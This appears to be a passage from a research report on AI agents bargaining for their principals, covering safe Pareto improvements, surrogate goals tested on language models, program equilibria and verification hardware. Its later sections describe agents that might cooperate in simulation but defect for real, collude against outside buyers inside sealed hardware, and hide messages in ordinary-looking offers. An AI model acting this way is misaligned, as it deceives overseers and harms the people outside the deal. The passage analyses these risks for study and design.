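The argument depends on two assumptions about the agents. The first is that they never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such an action doesn't affect their other choices. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. The parliaments don't need to know how often the commissions would have made demands. The change prevents a war in one case out of 16 if each commission would have made a demand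 a quarter of the time, and in every case if both would always have made one.

An ordinary deal would require the parliaments to know what their commissions would do. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes players who each expect to win a game of chicken and so see nothing to gain from a coin toss. Similarly, if each parliament expects its own commission to demand the desert and the other to yield, each expects 2 and will reject a deal that gives both countries 1. The new instructions avoid this problem because a country whose optimism turns out to be right still gets 2.

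Because the approach does without a forecast, it can repair outcomes that are bad for everyone but can't replace a lopsided deal with a better compromise. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which the agents end up at either (4, 0) or (0, 4), and the principals could have had (3, 3). If both results are equally likely, (3, 3) is better on average for both principals. But it isn't a safe improvement, because the principal who would have got 4 would get only 3.

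### Can the principals rely on the new instructions?

If Aliceland disarmed and Bobbesia didn't, Aliceland would get −5, so each parliament makes its instructions conditional on the other giving matching ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that two programs that can read each other's code can keep such an arrangement stable if the original game gives each principal at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores safe Pareto improvements built on commitments that others can verify afterwards.

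The commissions must also take the pretend war as seriously as a real one. A commission that knows nobody will die may demand the desert more often than it would if the war were real. The commissions would then play the two games differently, and the guarantee would fail. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that agents have no conflicting interests of their own, and suggest that the countries could pay human representatives according to the altered payoffs.

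Sometimes one principal can make the improvement alone. In another of their examples, two robots work on a project and share a resource that the second robot manages. The first robot would steal as much as it could, so the second restricts access, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal and tell it to value the remaining outcomes as it would have valued the corresponding ones with theft. The second robot then has no reason to restrict access. The robots still disagree about which project to work on, but each possible result is better for both owners by at least 1.

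There is often more than one safe improvement, and the principals may disagree about which to adopt. Suppose both commissions could make demands without an army in another way, one that peacefully gave Aliceland the whole desert. Aliceland would prefer instructions that replaced war with this outcome, while Bobbesia would prefer the original ones, so they would face a new bargaining problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a principal can accept any safe improvement the other side insists on, as long as no further safe improvement is possible, because even the less favourable one removes the war. Following that advice limits the damage but gives the other side a reason to insist.

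The desert example is also convenient because the original game already contains a harmless copy of the conflict. Sauerberg and Oesterheld create such copies with "token games", in which the agents choose between meaningless moves and the principals commit beforehand to turn each combination of moves into real actions. They tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Safe improvements were substantially more common when the principals could also pay each other depending on the result. But the payments generally made it harder to agree on an improvement, because the principals could also use them to shift gains between themselves. Random payoffs are a rough guide to real negotiations, so the comparison between methods is more informative than each method's success rate.

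### Surrogate goals

A principal can use the same idea against threats. Suppose a competitor threatens a business owner's agent that it will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless the owner leaves the local market. The owner can give the agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that the owner doesn't share, such as preventing the competitor from burning $100. If the agent gives this goal as much weight as preventing the advertisements, the competitor can threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and the competitor burns the money, the business is unharmed.

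Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation. Baumann published the first account, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), and compared the new goal to a honeypot.

Clifton's threat game shows the possible benefit of a surrogate goal. If the target's agent gives in, the target loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the threat is carried out, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Suppose the agent gives in half the time and the threatener always punishes a refusal. The threatener then expects to gain 1.5 and the target to lose 7.5. If the threat is against a surrogate goal, the threatener still expects to gain 1.5, but the target's expected loss falls to 2.5 because carrying out the threat no longer harms the target. The threatener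 loses nothing by going along with the change, which is an advantage over a commitment to refuse every threat.

For this to work, carrying out the surrogate threat must not harm the principal, and it must leave the threatener no worse off than carrying out the original one. The agent must also give in to both kinds of threat equally often. If it gives in to surrogate threats less often, the threatener will go back to real ones. If it gives in to them more often, threats become more profitable and the principal may face more of them. The threatener must believe that these conditions hold, even though the principal would prefer an agent that only pretends to care about burned money.

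Even if the real and surrogate threats are equal in every other way, the threatener has no reason to prefer the surrogate one. The owner could make the agent somewhat less willing to give in to real threats, but a threatener who hadn't noticed the surrogate goal would then meet more refusals and might respond by carrying out the real threats.

The threatener may also know better than the target how much it would lose by carrying out a threat, as Baumann points out in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019). In Clifton's game, suppose one threatener loses 2.5 instead of 2 by burning money, perhaps because doing so looks ridiculous. It expects only 1.25 from the surrogate threat, so it sticks to the real one. If the agent gave in to surrogate threats 55% of the time, this threatener would switch, but a threatener who loses only 2 either way would then expect 1.85 instead of 1.5. An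 agent that can't tell the two threateners apart has to choose between attracting more threats and leaving some real ones in place.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours, and the surrogate threat is to burn the company's own money. The researchers measured how often an unmodified model gave in to the ordinary threat, and then how closely the modified model's response to the surrogate threat matched that rate.

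The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt and ask the model to adopt one. It performed much worse than the two main alternatives. One was to train the model on responses that treated both threats alike, which gave the closest match. The other was a three-step procedure:

1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the scenario with the corresponding ordinary threat.
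3. In a fresh context, the model responds to the rewritten scenario.

Because the model sees only the ordinary threat in the last step, it can't reason that refusing would do no real harm. This procedure matched the original behaviour almost as well as training did, and it had fewer side effects. The researchers also tested 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, so the models' choices should have stayed the same. By a rough estimate, the three-step procedure changed those choices by 1–5 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for the trained models.

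These results show that a model can treat two threats alike in a simple setting. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and could only give in or refuse. Some tended never to give in, which would have made treating both threats alike trivial, so the researchers adjusted the instructions to get more varied behaviour. The experiment had no real threatener, so nobody had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or which threat to make. A threatener might find the three-step procedure hard to believe in, since a company could switch it off when a surrogate threat arrived.

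*Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a plan to test models for behaviour and reasoning that could accidentally rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs).

### Programs that renegotiate

A safe improvement benefits everyone once everyone has adopted it, but each principal must first want to do so. A company might worry that its agent will bargain less effectively if others know it is willing to renegotiate. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask when each side would choose to renegotiate for its own reasons. In their model, the principals forecast what the other side will do, but the forecasts may be wrong.

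In their example, two assistants schedule a meeting. The principals get 3 and 1 if both assistants choose the first slot, 1 and 3 if both choose the second, and 1 each if both choose the third. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each principal thinks the other's assistant will probably give way, so each submits a program that always chooses that principal's favourite slot, and the meeting doesn't happen.

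Each principal could instead submit a *renegotiation program*, which contains the original program as a default and can read the other side's program. It first works out what would happen if both sides followed their defaults. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. The two assistants could still insist on their favourite slots by default, but agree to meet in the third.

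DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each principal expects to do at least as well with some renegotiation program as without one. The main condition is that nobody punishes a program merely for being willing to renegotiate. If the renegotiation fails, the program does exactly what its default would have done, and if it succeeds, its principal is at least as well off. Because this shows only that renegotiating isn't worse, the researchers also assume that principals prefer to renegotiate when they expect to do equally well either way.

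The programs must still agree on an improvement, which is the selection problem again. As a partial solution, the researchers have each program name a *set* of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, a rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Both programs must use the same rule, but the principals have no reason to disagree about which one, because they can adjust their sets to make up for any difference between rules.

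In the scheduling case, the first principal's program can add to its set every outcome that gives the second principal exactly 1 and the first at least 1. The second principal would get 1 even from the first principal's favourite slot, so this addition gives the second side no new reason to hold out. The second principal's program can do the reverse. The two additions overlap at the outcome that gives each principal 1, so neither gets less than that. A program should add these outcomes only when the talks would otherwise end in something worse, because the shared rule might pick (1, 1) when the first principal could have had 3.

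In general, if both sides do this, each principal gets at least the lowest payoff it would receive in any efficient outcome. The researchers call this payoff the *Pareto meet minimum*. They also show that their argument can't guarantee more, because some forecasts would lead both principals to offer nothing better.

This guarantee helps more when failure is worse. In a version of the desert game with only the two army options, a country gets at least 0 from any efficient outcome, so the guarantee gives each side at least 0 instead of the −3 it would get from war. In the telescope case, the efficient outcomes include research only and public evenings only, so the minimum is (0, 0), the same as leaving the telescope idle, and the guarantee doesn't help. It protects the parties only from outcomes worse than giving the other side everything it wants, which makes it more useful for preventing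 wars than for settling ordinary contracts.

The proof also requires that both sides know all the payoffs and can read each other's programs exactly, so it doesn't address private information. And it assumes that if one program adds these outcomes to its set, the other won't respond by narrowing its own. That seems doubtful, because a principal that is sure of its minimum risks less by holding out for its favourite outcome, and so might well offer a narrower set. A program could add the outcomes only on condition that the other side doesn't do this, but the theorem would need a new proof for such programs.

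### Does cheaper failure lead to harder demands?

The same worry applies to the principals' initial demands. A safe Pareto improvement is safe for a given way of bargaining, but if the principals know that failure will be less bad for them, they may tell their agents to bargain harder.

In the castings case, the companies averaged $10,500 each when each committed to an extreme price half the time, and they got nothing whenever both committed. A company that stayed flexible while the other committed gained $7,000. Because $7,000 is also the Pareto meet minimum in this game, suppose that renegotiation gives each company that amount whenever both commit. Committing is then never worse than staying flexible, and it is better whenever the other company is flexible. If both companies therefore always commit, each gets $7,000, which is $3,500 less than they averaged without renegotiation.

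The companies could avoid this by fixing their demands before they discuss renegotiation. Or each could agree to renegotiate only with an agent that would have made the same demands anyway, although that is hard to check.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a scheme that leaves the companies' incentives unchanged. The companies agree that if both commit to an extreme price, they will still sign the $98,000 contract but pay the whole $28,000 gain to an outsider. They sell the right to this payment in advance. An outsider who expects both to commit a quarter of the time would pay up to $7,000 for it, or $3,500 for each company. The companies have no new reason to commit, because they still get nothing from the contract when they clash. If the outsider pays the full $7,000, their average gain rises from $10,500 to $14,000 each, as much as if they had never clashed.

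Only the outsider needs a forecast, because any positive price leaves the companies better off. The companies must not make other commitments before the sale, because they could use them to make a clash more likely and so raise the price. The outsider must have no influence on the talks, and the price must stay secret until the talks end, so that neither company learns from it what the other is likely to do. The companies also need a contract that still binds them after a clash, when both would rather keep the $28,000.

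## Does it help if the systems can inspect each other?

Several of the remedies in the previous section work only if one side can see how the other side's agent makes decisions. A threatener has to believe in a surrogate goal, and the renegotiation programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues describe have to read each other's code. This is easier to arrange for software than for human negotiators, but "transparency" can mean four different things. In the castings case, they are:

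- *Readable rules*: the foundry shows the manufacturer's agent the program that its own agent uses to make decisions.
- *Disclosed information*: the foundry proves that a three-week delivery costs it $74,000.
- *Proof of execution*: the foundry proves that its latest offer came from the rule it had published.
- *Audit records*: each company can check afterwards what its agent offered and what information it used.

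Letting the other side read an agent's decision rule can make its promises credible, but the other side still won't know what a delivery costs, and disclosing that cost doesn't commit anyone to a fair price. Proof that an agent ran the rule it disclosed matters when one company doubts the other's honesty. Audit records mostly help a company supervise its own agent.

### Programs that read each other

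Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied what happens when players submit computer programs instead of choosing actions themselves. Each program can read the other's text before it acts. Tennenholtz's example has two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each would most like to keep their own space closed while the other's is open, but both prefer two open disks to two closed ones. This is a prisoner's dilemma, here with typical payoffs:

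| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players meet only once, so neither can punish a betrayal later. If they simply choose actions, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. But suppose both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The two texts match, so both players get 3. The program checks the other program's text before acting, so it can punish a betrayal without a second round. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs alone, which makes the pair a *program equilibrium*.

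This program is fragile because it compares text rather than behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. If two developers had the same idea but wrote it differently, their programs would defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to a war between "incompatible cliques" in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

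### Cooperation between programs that differ

Barasz and colleagues had programs search for proofs instead of comparing texts. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds no proof, it defects, so no opponent can exploit it.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each one's choice depends on the other's. Mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation. They cooperate, which follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. According to the theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true. This reasoning can itself be written as a proof, so by Löb's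 theorem P is provable, and both FairBots cooperate. They can cooperate even if their developers wrote them in different programming languages.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, although it could get 4 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, and designed PrudentBot to avoid it by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against unconditional cooperators, so a principal whose agent always cooperates would do badly against it.

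Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simpler method based on simulation. With a small probability, say 5%, the program cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but every layer has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain lasts 20 layers on average. The last layer always cooperates, and every earlier layer copies it. Against this program, one that always defects gets 4 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.15, compared with the 3 it would get by cooperating.

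Some of these methods also work with each other. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) proved that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot, and also with PrudentBot if PrudentBot's test allows for the simulating program's small chance of cooperating outright. The program that matches copies cooperates with none of them. Developers therefore don't all have to choose the same method, at least in the prisoner's dilemma, where everyone knows which outcome counts as cooperation.

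Proofs about arbitrary code are rarely practical. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played randomly.

Language models may be better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a random string. Newer models can presumably do better. But this was an easy question about a single harmless partner, and nobody had written the strategies to mislead a reader. In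 a second experiment, agents wrote programs for each other to read. Only agents told to deceive put tricks in their code, and they didn't score much better than their opponents.

In Glass's game, each strategy is a short document written in ordinary language instead of code. A language model reads two of them and decides whether the first player shares a sum equally or takes it all. Of nine strategies, the seven whose choices depended on the other player scored higher than "always share" and "always take". A language model can recognise the same policy in different words, but it can also misread a cooperative one. In this game, a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as they lost by giving one, so they lost much more by looking hostile by mistake than by being too generous by mistake. Glass chose the nine strategies himself, and a different set could produce a different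 ranking.

### Reading the code doesn't settle the price

Readable programs can support outcomes other than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any possible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to hurt it. Each program plays its part in the planned outcome if the other players submitted the expected programs, and punishes any player who submitted a different one.

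In the castings case, each company can guarantee itself the profit it would make without a contract. One pair of programs could therefore hold the companies to three-week delivery at $98,000, while another could hold them to the same delivery at $84,000, which gives the manufacturer the whole gain. A third pair could hold them to the six-week contract at $90,000, which is worse for both companies than the best available deal. With any of these pairs in place, neither company can do better by replacing only its own program, so readable code can make a bargaining failure as stable as a fair bargain.

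Someone still has to choose the outcome that the programs enforce. If the university's program punishes any schedule except the Kalai–Smorodinsky one, and the museum's punishes any except the egalitarian one, the telescope stays idle even if each program can read the other's code perfectly. In Glass's tournament, two strategies clashed in a similar way. One took the money from players who were generous to everyone, because their generosity supports exploiters. The other took it from anyone who would exploit such generous players. The two strategies took from each other, even though both were willing to cooperate and each could read the other's principle.

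Agents that can read each other's rules can search for a compromise more easily, because each can see which norms the other accepts instead of guessing from its behaviour. This helps only if some norms are acceptable to both.

### "I reveal if you reveal"

A program's text needn't contain the facts its principal wants to hide, such as the lowest price the foundry would accept for its used press. If the foundry could prove its cost, secrecy might disappear by itself, through what economists call *unravelling*. A foundry with the highest possible cost would prove it, to avoid being mistaken for one with a lower cost. The buyer would then take silence as a sign of a lower cost, so the foundry with the next-highest cost would prove its own, and so on until only the foundry with the lowest cost had nothing to gain from proving it.

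*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a case in which a strong party refuses inspection. Two countries dispute a territory, and the first offers a split without knowing whether the second has a weak army or a strong one. If the first thinks a weak army is likely enough, it makes a low offer, and a strong opponent goes to war. The second country could let inspectors confirm its strength, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose a surprise attack would gain the first country 10 if it hit the right place and lose it 15 if it hit the wrong one. At even odds, an attack loses 2.5 on average, so the first country won't risk it. After an inspection, it would know where to attack. A strong second country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two go to war even though both would rather avoid it.

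The solution is to make disclosure conditional. The second country binds itself to admit inspectors only if the first has bound itself to leave the weak point alone and to offer a split that reflects what the inspectors find. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove a general theorem for players who each submit a device that can condition both its actions and its disclosures on the other players' devices. These devices can sustain a possible outcome in equilibrium if and only if each player, knowing its own secret, expects at least as much from it as it would get if the others punished it. Every efficient agreement that meets this minimum can therefore be sustained.

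The proof describes a device that works as follows:

1. If all the other devices are the expected ones, it reveals its owner's information and plays its part in the agreed outcome.
2. If one player submits a different device, it reveals nothing to that player.
3. It then joins the others in punishing that player, who has to respond without knowing their secrets.

This avoids Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result because nobody can submit a false valuation. Suppose the press is worth $60,000 to the manufacturer and $40,000 to the foundry. In the split-the-difference auction, they missed the deal because the manufacturer bid less than the press was worth to it and the foundry asked for more. With conditional disclosure, each agent reveals its figure only if the other does the same and is bound to trade at the midpoint, so they trade at $50,000. Over all possible values and costs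 in that example, the expected gain rises from about $14,100 to the full $16,700.

The general proof uses devices that recognise each other exactly. Di Giovanni and Clifton also adapt the simulation method so that exact recognition isn't needed. Their program reveals its information if simulations show that the others will reveal theirs and cooperate. It also has a small chance of revealing unconditionally, which stops the programs from waiting for each other forever, and a shared random signal makes them all do this together. This leaves a little room for exploitation. If the chance is 1%, a cheat can expect to gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

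Inspecting a system's code may expose secrets that the system is supposed to reveal selectively. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed system that deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on something it shouldn't. Neither approach helps if a party can't prove its secret. The foundry can document its overtime costs, but the value of a press to the manufacturer depends on plans and forecasts that an inspector can't measure.

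### Proof of the data and proof of the rule

Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, studies agents that have only estimates of what a deal is worth. The seller promises to leave the buyer a share η of the value, and the buyer tells its agent to insist on a share σ. Each agent applies its rule to its own estimate, m_S for the seller's and m_B for the buyer's. They can trade only if

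(1 − η)m_S ≤ (1 − σ)m_B.

Suppose both companies in the castings case think the manufacturer should keep 25% of what a three-week delivery is worth to it. The manufacturer's agent puts that value at $132,000, so it will pay at most $99,000. The foundry's agent estimates it at $140,000, so it asks for $105,000. They don't trade, although any price between $84,000 and $112,000 would benefit both companies. If each agent is equally likely to have the higher estimate, two agents that follow this same rule will fail to agree half the time. If the foundry had promised the manufacturer 30% instead, its agent would have asked for $98,000 and won the contract.

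Whether proof helps here depends on what it proves. The foundry could prove which data its agent received, perhaps records showing how much early delivery had saved similar customers. If the manufacturer's agent then raises its own estimate to $140,000, it can accept $105,000. Xie calls this *signal attestation*, and it can justify a high price. *Execution attestation* proves that the price came from the promised rule. Because the foundry had been honest, this proof would leave the manufacturer's estimate at $132,000 and the $105,000 offer unacceptable. It helps when the buyer suspects that the seller's agent has ignored the rule and asked for as much as it thinks the buyer will pay.

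Buyers have some reason for that suspicion. Xie cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra in which personalised prices raised a firm's expected profit by 19% over the best uniform price and cut consumers' total gains by 23%, although more than 60% of consumers paid less.

Verification may also change the instructions that the principals give. In a numerical example, Xie lets the seller choose between restrained and flexible pricing, while the buyer demands either 5% or 25% of the estimated value. Without attestation, the seller chooses flexible pricing and the buyer demands 25%. With it, the seller chooses restraint, and proof of that restraint lets the buyer demand only 5%. Xie sets the buyer's cost of running the stricter policy at 0.223, in units where the product is worth either 1 or 3. From the payoffs Xie reports, the buyer switches only if that cost is between about 0.220 and 0.228.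 The example therefore shows that verification can soften both sides' demands, but not that it usually will.

Sellers may also provide too little proof or too much. Suppose proof of execution costs the foundry $2,000, earns it $1,500 in extra business and saves the manufacturer $3,000 in checks. The foundry won't buy it, although the two companies together would gain $2,500. Now suppose proof of the data costs $2,000 and lets the foundry charge $5,000 more for a deal that would have happened anyway. The foundry will buy it, and the companies together will lose $2,000. Under Xie's general condition, sellers provide too little verification when its net effect on buyers and others is positive, and too much when that effect is negative.

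### What companies could build now

The most practical tool is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how such hardware provides *attestation*. The processor computes a fingerprint of the code and data in the protected area, then signs a report containing it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The other company checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected program's. That company must trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone must have read the program to know what it does.

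Researchers have applied this to AI agents. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, which measures an agent's code, language model, input, policy and result, and returns a report that the user can verify. The report includes a number that the user supplied with the request, so the user can tell it from an old one. For a foundry's agent, such a report could show that a particular model received a particular request and produced a particular price under the published policy.

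A *zero-knowledge proof* shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, and it doesn't depend on protected hardware. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes secure hardware as the computationally efficient alternative and calls zero-knowledge proofs "prohibitive". *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme thesis from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), similarly treats secure hardware as practical today but with weaker guarantees, and advanced cryptography as not yet practical for many uses. It suggests hardware for low-stakes deals, and cryptography where the stakes are high and the computation is either small or worth the overhead.

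ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme has nearly £50 million to develop tools and theory for agents that negotiate and verify agreements on people's behalf. Its test site, the Arena, is due to open in early 2027. Agents there will run organisations in a small UK economy with real products and payments. ARIA plans to score agents on how well they complete their tasks and whether they follow their security policies. It also plans to let some teams enter only to make other agents break their policies. These attacks matter because a protocol that works between cooperative researchers may fail against a company that profits from breaking it.

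The same hardware can produce records for later audits. *VET Your Agent* (2025) includes a prototype trading agent with a verified record of its decisions that a person can inspect on screen. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a method for proving that a specific model produced a specific output, which an ordinary log can't do. Such records would let the manufacturer discover that its agent had turned down three weeks at $93,000 because nobody had told it what early delivery was worth, though too late to save that negotiation. Records can also discourage overcharging if buyers can link each offer to a lasting identity. In Xie's model, a seller that can reset its identity has much less reason not to overcharge.

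### Does source code reveal what a neural network will do?

Reading the code is enough to understand a program that compares two texts, but a language model's code is mostly instructions for multiplying large tables of numbers, and the model's behaviour depends on billions of those numbers. Attestation can prove which numbers the foundry's agent used, but the manufacturer still can't tell from them whether the agent will negotiate fairly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner make the same distinction between the programs in their experiments, which people can inspect and sometimes formally verify, and the "opaque neural weights" of the models that wrote them.

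Simulation gets around part of this problem, since an agent can run a copy of the other side's network without understanding it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) shows that, with a shared source of randomness, programs that simulate each other can support the full range of outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem. But a network that can tell a simulation from a real negotiation could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real negotiation. Di Giovanni and Clifton hide the depth of the simulation from their programs for this reason. It would be much harder to remove every clue that a language model could use to recognise a simulation.

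There is little evidence on whether learning agents find these equilibria on their own. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) mentions only one published study of machine learning in program games, by Adrian Hutter. His agents had the structure of Oesterheld's simulating program, with only a few parameters to learn. They reliably learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma but had much more trouble in chicken, where they also had to settle which side would give way. Di Giovanni and Clifton thought neural networks could replace parts of their program, but left open how to do it. They also doubted that independently trained networks would understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

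A company could instead put a short, readable program around the language model. The model would conduct the conversation, but the program would have to approve every contract, under a rule such as "never ask for more than the promised share of the estimated value". The other side could then verify the limit without understanding the model, but it would not learn how the model behaves within that limit, such as whether it bluffs about deadlines.

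### How inspection can make things worse

Tennenholtz's players submit their programs at the same time. If one company can publish its program first and can't change it afterwards, readable code helps that company win the commitment race. Without access to the code, the foundry's agent might take a $91,000 limit for a bluff and hold out for more. If the agent can verify that no argument will change the limit, its best option is to accept.

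Showing its code is also dangerous for a flexible agent, because the code may reveal the lowest price it accepts. Even if the foundry publishes its agent's rule without the cost figures, a rule such as "ask for 20% more than the cost" lets the other side calculate the cost as soon as the agent names a price. ARIA's thesis warns that early versions of these agents may leak information if people adopt them widely.

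The most serious objection is that systems that can inspect each other could collude against people outside the negotiation. Suppose two foundries bid for the castings. They face a prisoner's dilemma, since both earn more if neither undercuts the other, but here their cooperation harms the manufacturer. Human cartels usually depend on repeated dealings, because a member that cheats then risks a price war later. Two programs that read each other could keep the price high in a single auction, by the same reasoning that made cooperation stable for Tennenholtz's programmers. ARIA lists this among the programme's risks and says that agents skilled in cryptography might "collude and cartelise against humans".

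A competition authority that could read both foundries' programs would find such a condition quickly. But if the agents inspect each other only inside sealed hardware, the hardware that keeps each foundry's costs private also hides the cartel from the manufacturer. Audit records would help only if someone other than the two foundries could read them, and the agents might still hide messages in ordinary-looking offers.

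## Would a shared mediator or binding mechanism do better?

Two agents that can read each other's code still have to settle on a price, and they may do so at the expense of people outside the talks. The companies could instead leave part of the decision to a shared mechanism, such as one system that acts for both, a mediator that proposes terms, or a contract that a program enforces. Each needs a rule for weighing one side's gains against the other's, and the parties may still have reasons to lie.

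### One system for both sides

Suppose the university and the museum drop their separate agents and let a single system schedule the telescope. The best-known argument about what such a system should maximise comes from the economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states his theorem with three conditions:

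- Each party ranks gambles by expected utility.
- The system also ranks gambles by expected utility, on a scale of its own.
- If every party likes one gamble at least as much as another, the system ranks it at least as high. If some party also strictly prefers it, the system ranks it higher.

A system that meets these conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. For the telescope, it maximises wx + (1 − w)y, where x is the university's utility, y is the museum's and w is the university's weight.

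By the third condition, two schedules that are equally good for both parties must get the same score, so the score can depend only on x and y. If the parties toss a coin between two schedules, each party's expected utility is the average of its utilities for the two schedules, and the system's score for the coin toss must be the average of its scores for them. Only a weighted sum of x and y, perhaps with a constant added, always meets this requirement.

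The theorem doesn't specify the weights, which determine the schedule the system picks. If w is below 1/6, the system picks public evenings only. Between 1/6 and 4/9 it picks shared nights, and above 4/9 it picks research only. The Kalai–Smorodinsky schedule maximises the weighted sum only if w is exactly 4/9, where every mixture of the shared-nights and research-only options gives the same sum. The parties would therefore argue as hard about the weights as they would have about the schedule. The right weights also depend on the units each party uses to measure its utility.

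Greaves reports that critics have questioned the conditions too. Suppose shared nights are impossible and w is 1/3. Then research only and public evenings only both score 20/3. A system that follows expected utility must be indifferent between tossing a coin for the telescope and giving it to the university, though many people would think the coin toss fairer.

### When the principals expect different things

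Harsanyi's formula works when everyone agrees on the probabilities, but Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) showed in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* that it can fail when they don't. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

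If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. But they could tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. If Alice has more than two thirds of the weight, it gives her the cake whatever the colour, and if she has less than one third, it gives the cake to Bob. In between, it cuts the cake in half. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these options tie, but *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves that even then at least one person expects less than 27.

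The weights therefore have to change as the system learns. If principal j starts with weight wⱼ and gave probability Pⱼ(o) to what the system has since observed, its new weight is proportional to wⱼ × Pⱼ(o). The system must also use each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal. Desai and colleagues proved that if each principal judges a policy in advance by its own beliefs, the policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it follows this rule for some starting weights.

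Suppose two principals start with weights of 0.5 each, and one gives an event a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.3. If the event happens, multiplying each principal's weight by the probability they gave produces 0.45 and 0.15. Dividing both by their sum, 0.6, gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

| | Principal who said 0.9 | Principal who said 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
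| Weight if the event happens | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Weight if it doesn't | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Each principal expects their own weight to rise to about 0.69 on average, given what they believe. They can't both be right, but these expectations are why both would agree to the rule.

Suppose the event is a satellite launch that doesn't affect the value of any schedule, and the university gives a 0.9 probability that it will go ahead. If it does, the university's weight rises to 0.75 and the telescope is used only for research. If it doesn't, the weight falls to 0.125 and the telescope is used only for public evenings. Either way, one of them gets nothing. Before the outcome is known, though, the university expects 18 and the museum expects 7. Without the bet, a schedule worth 18 to the university would leave the museum only 1.6.

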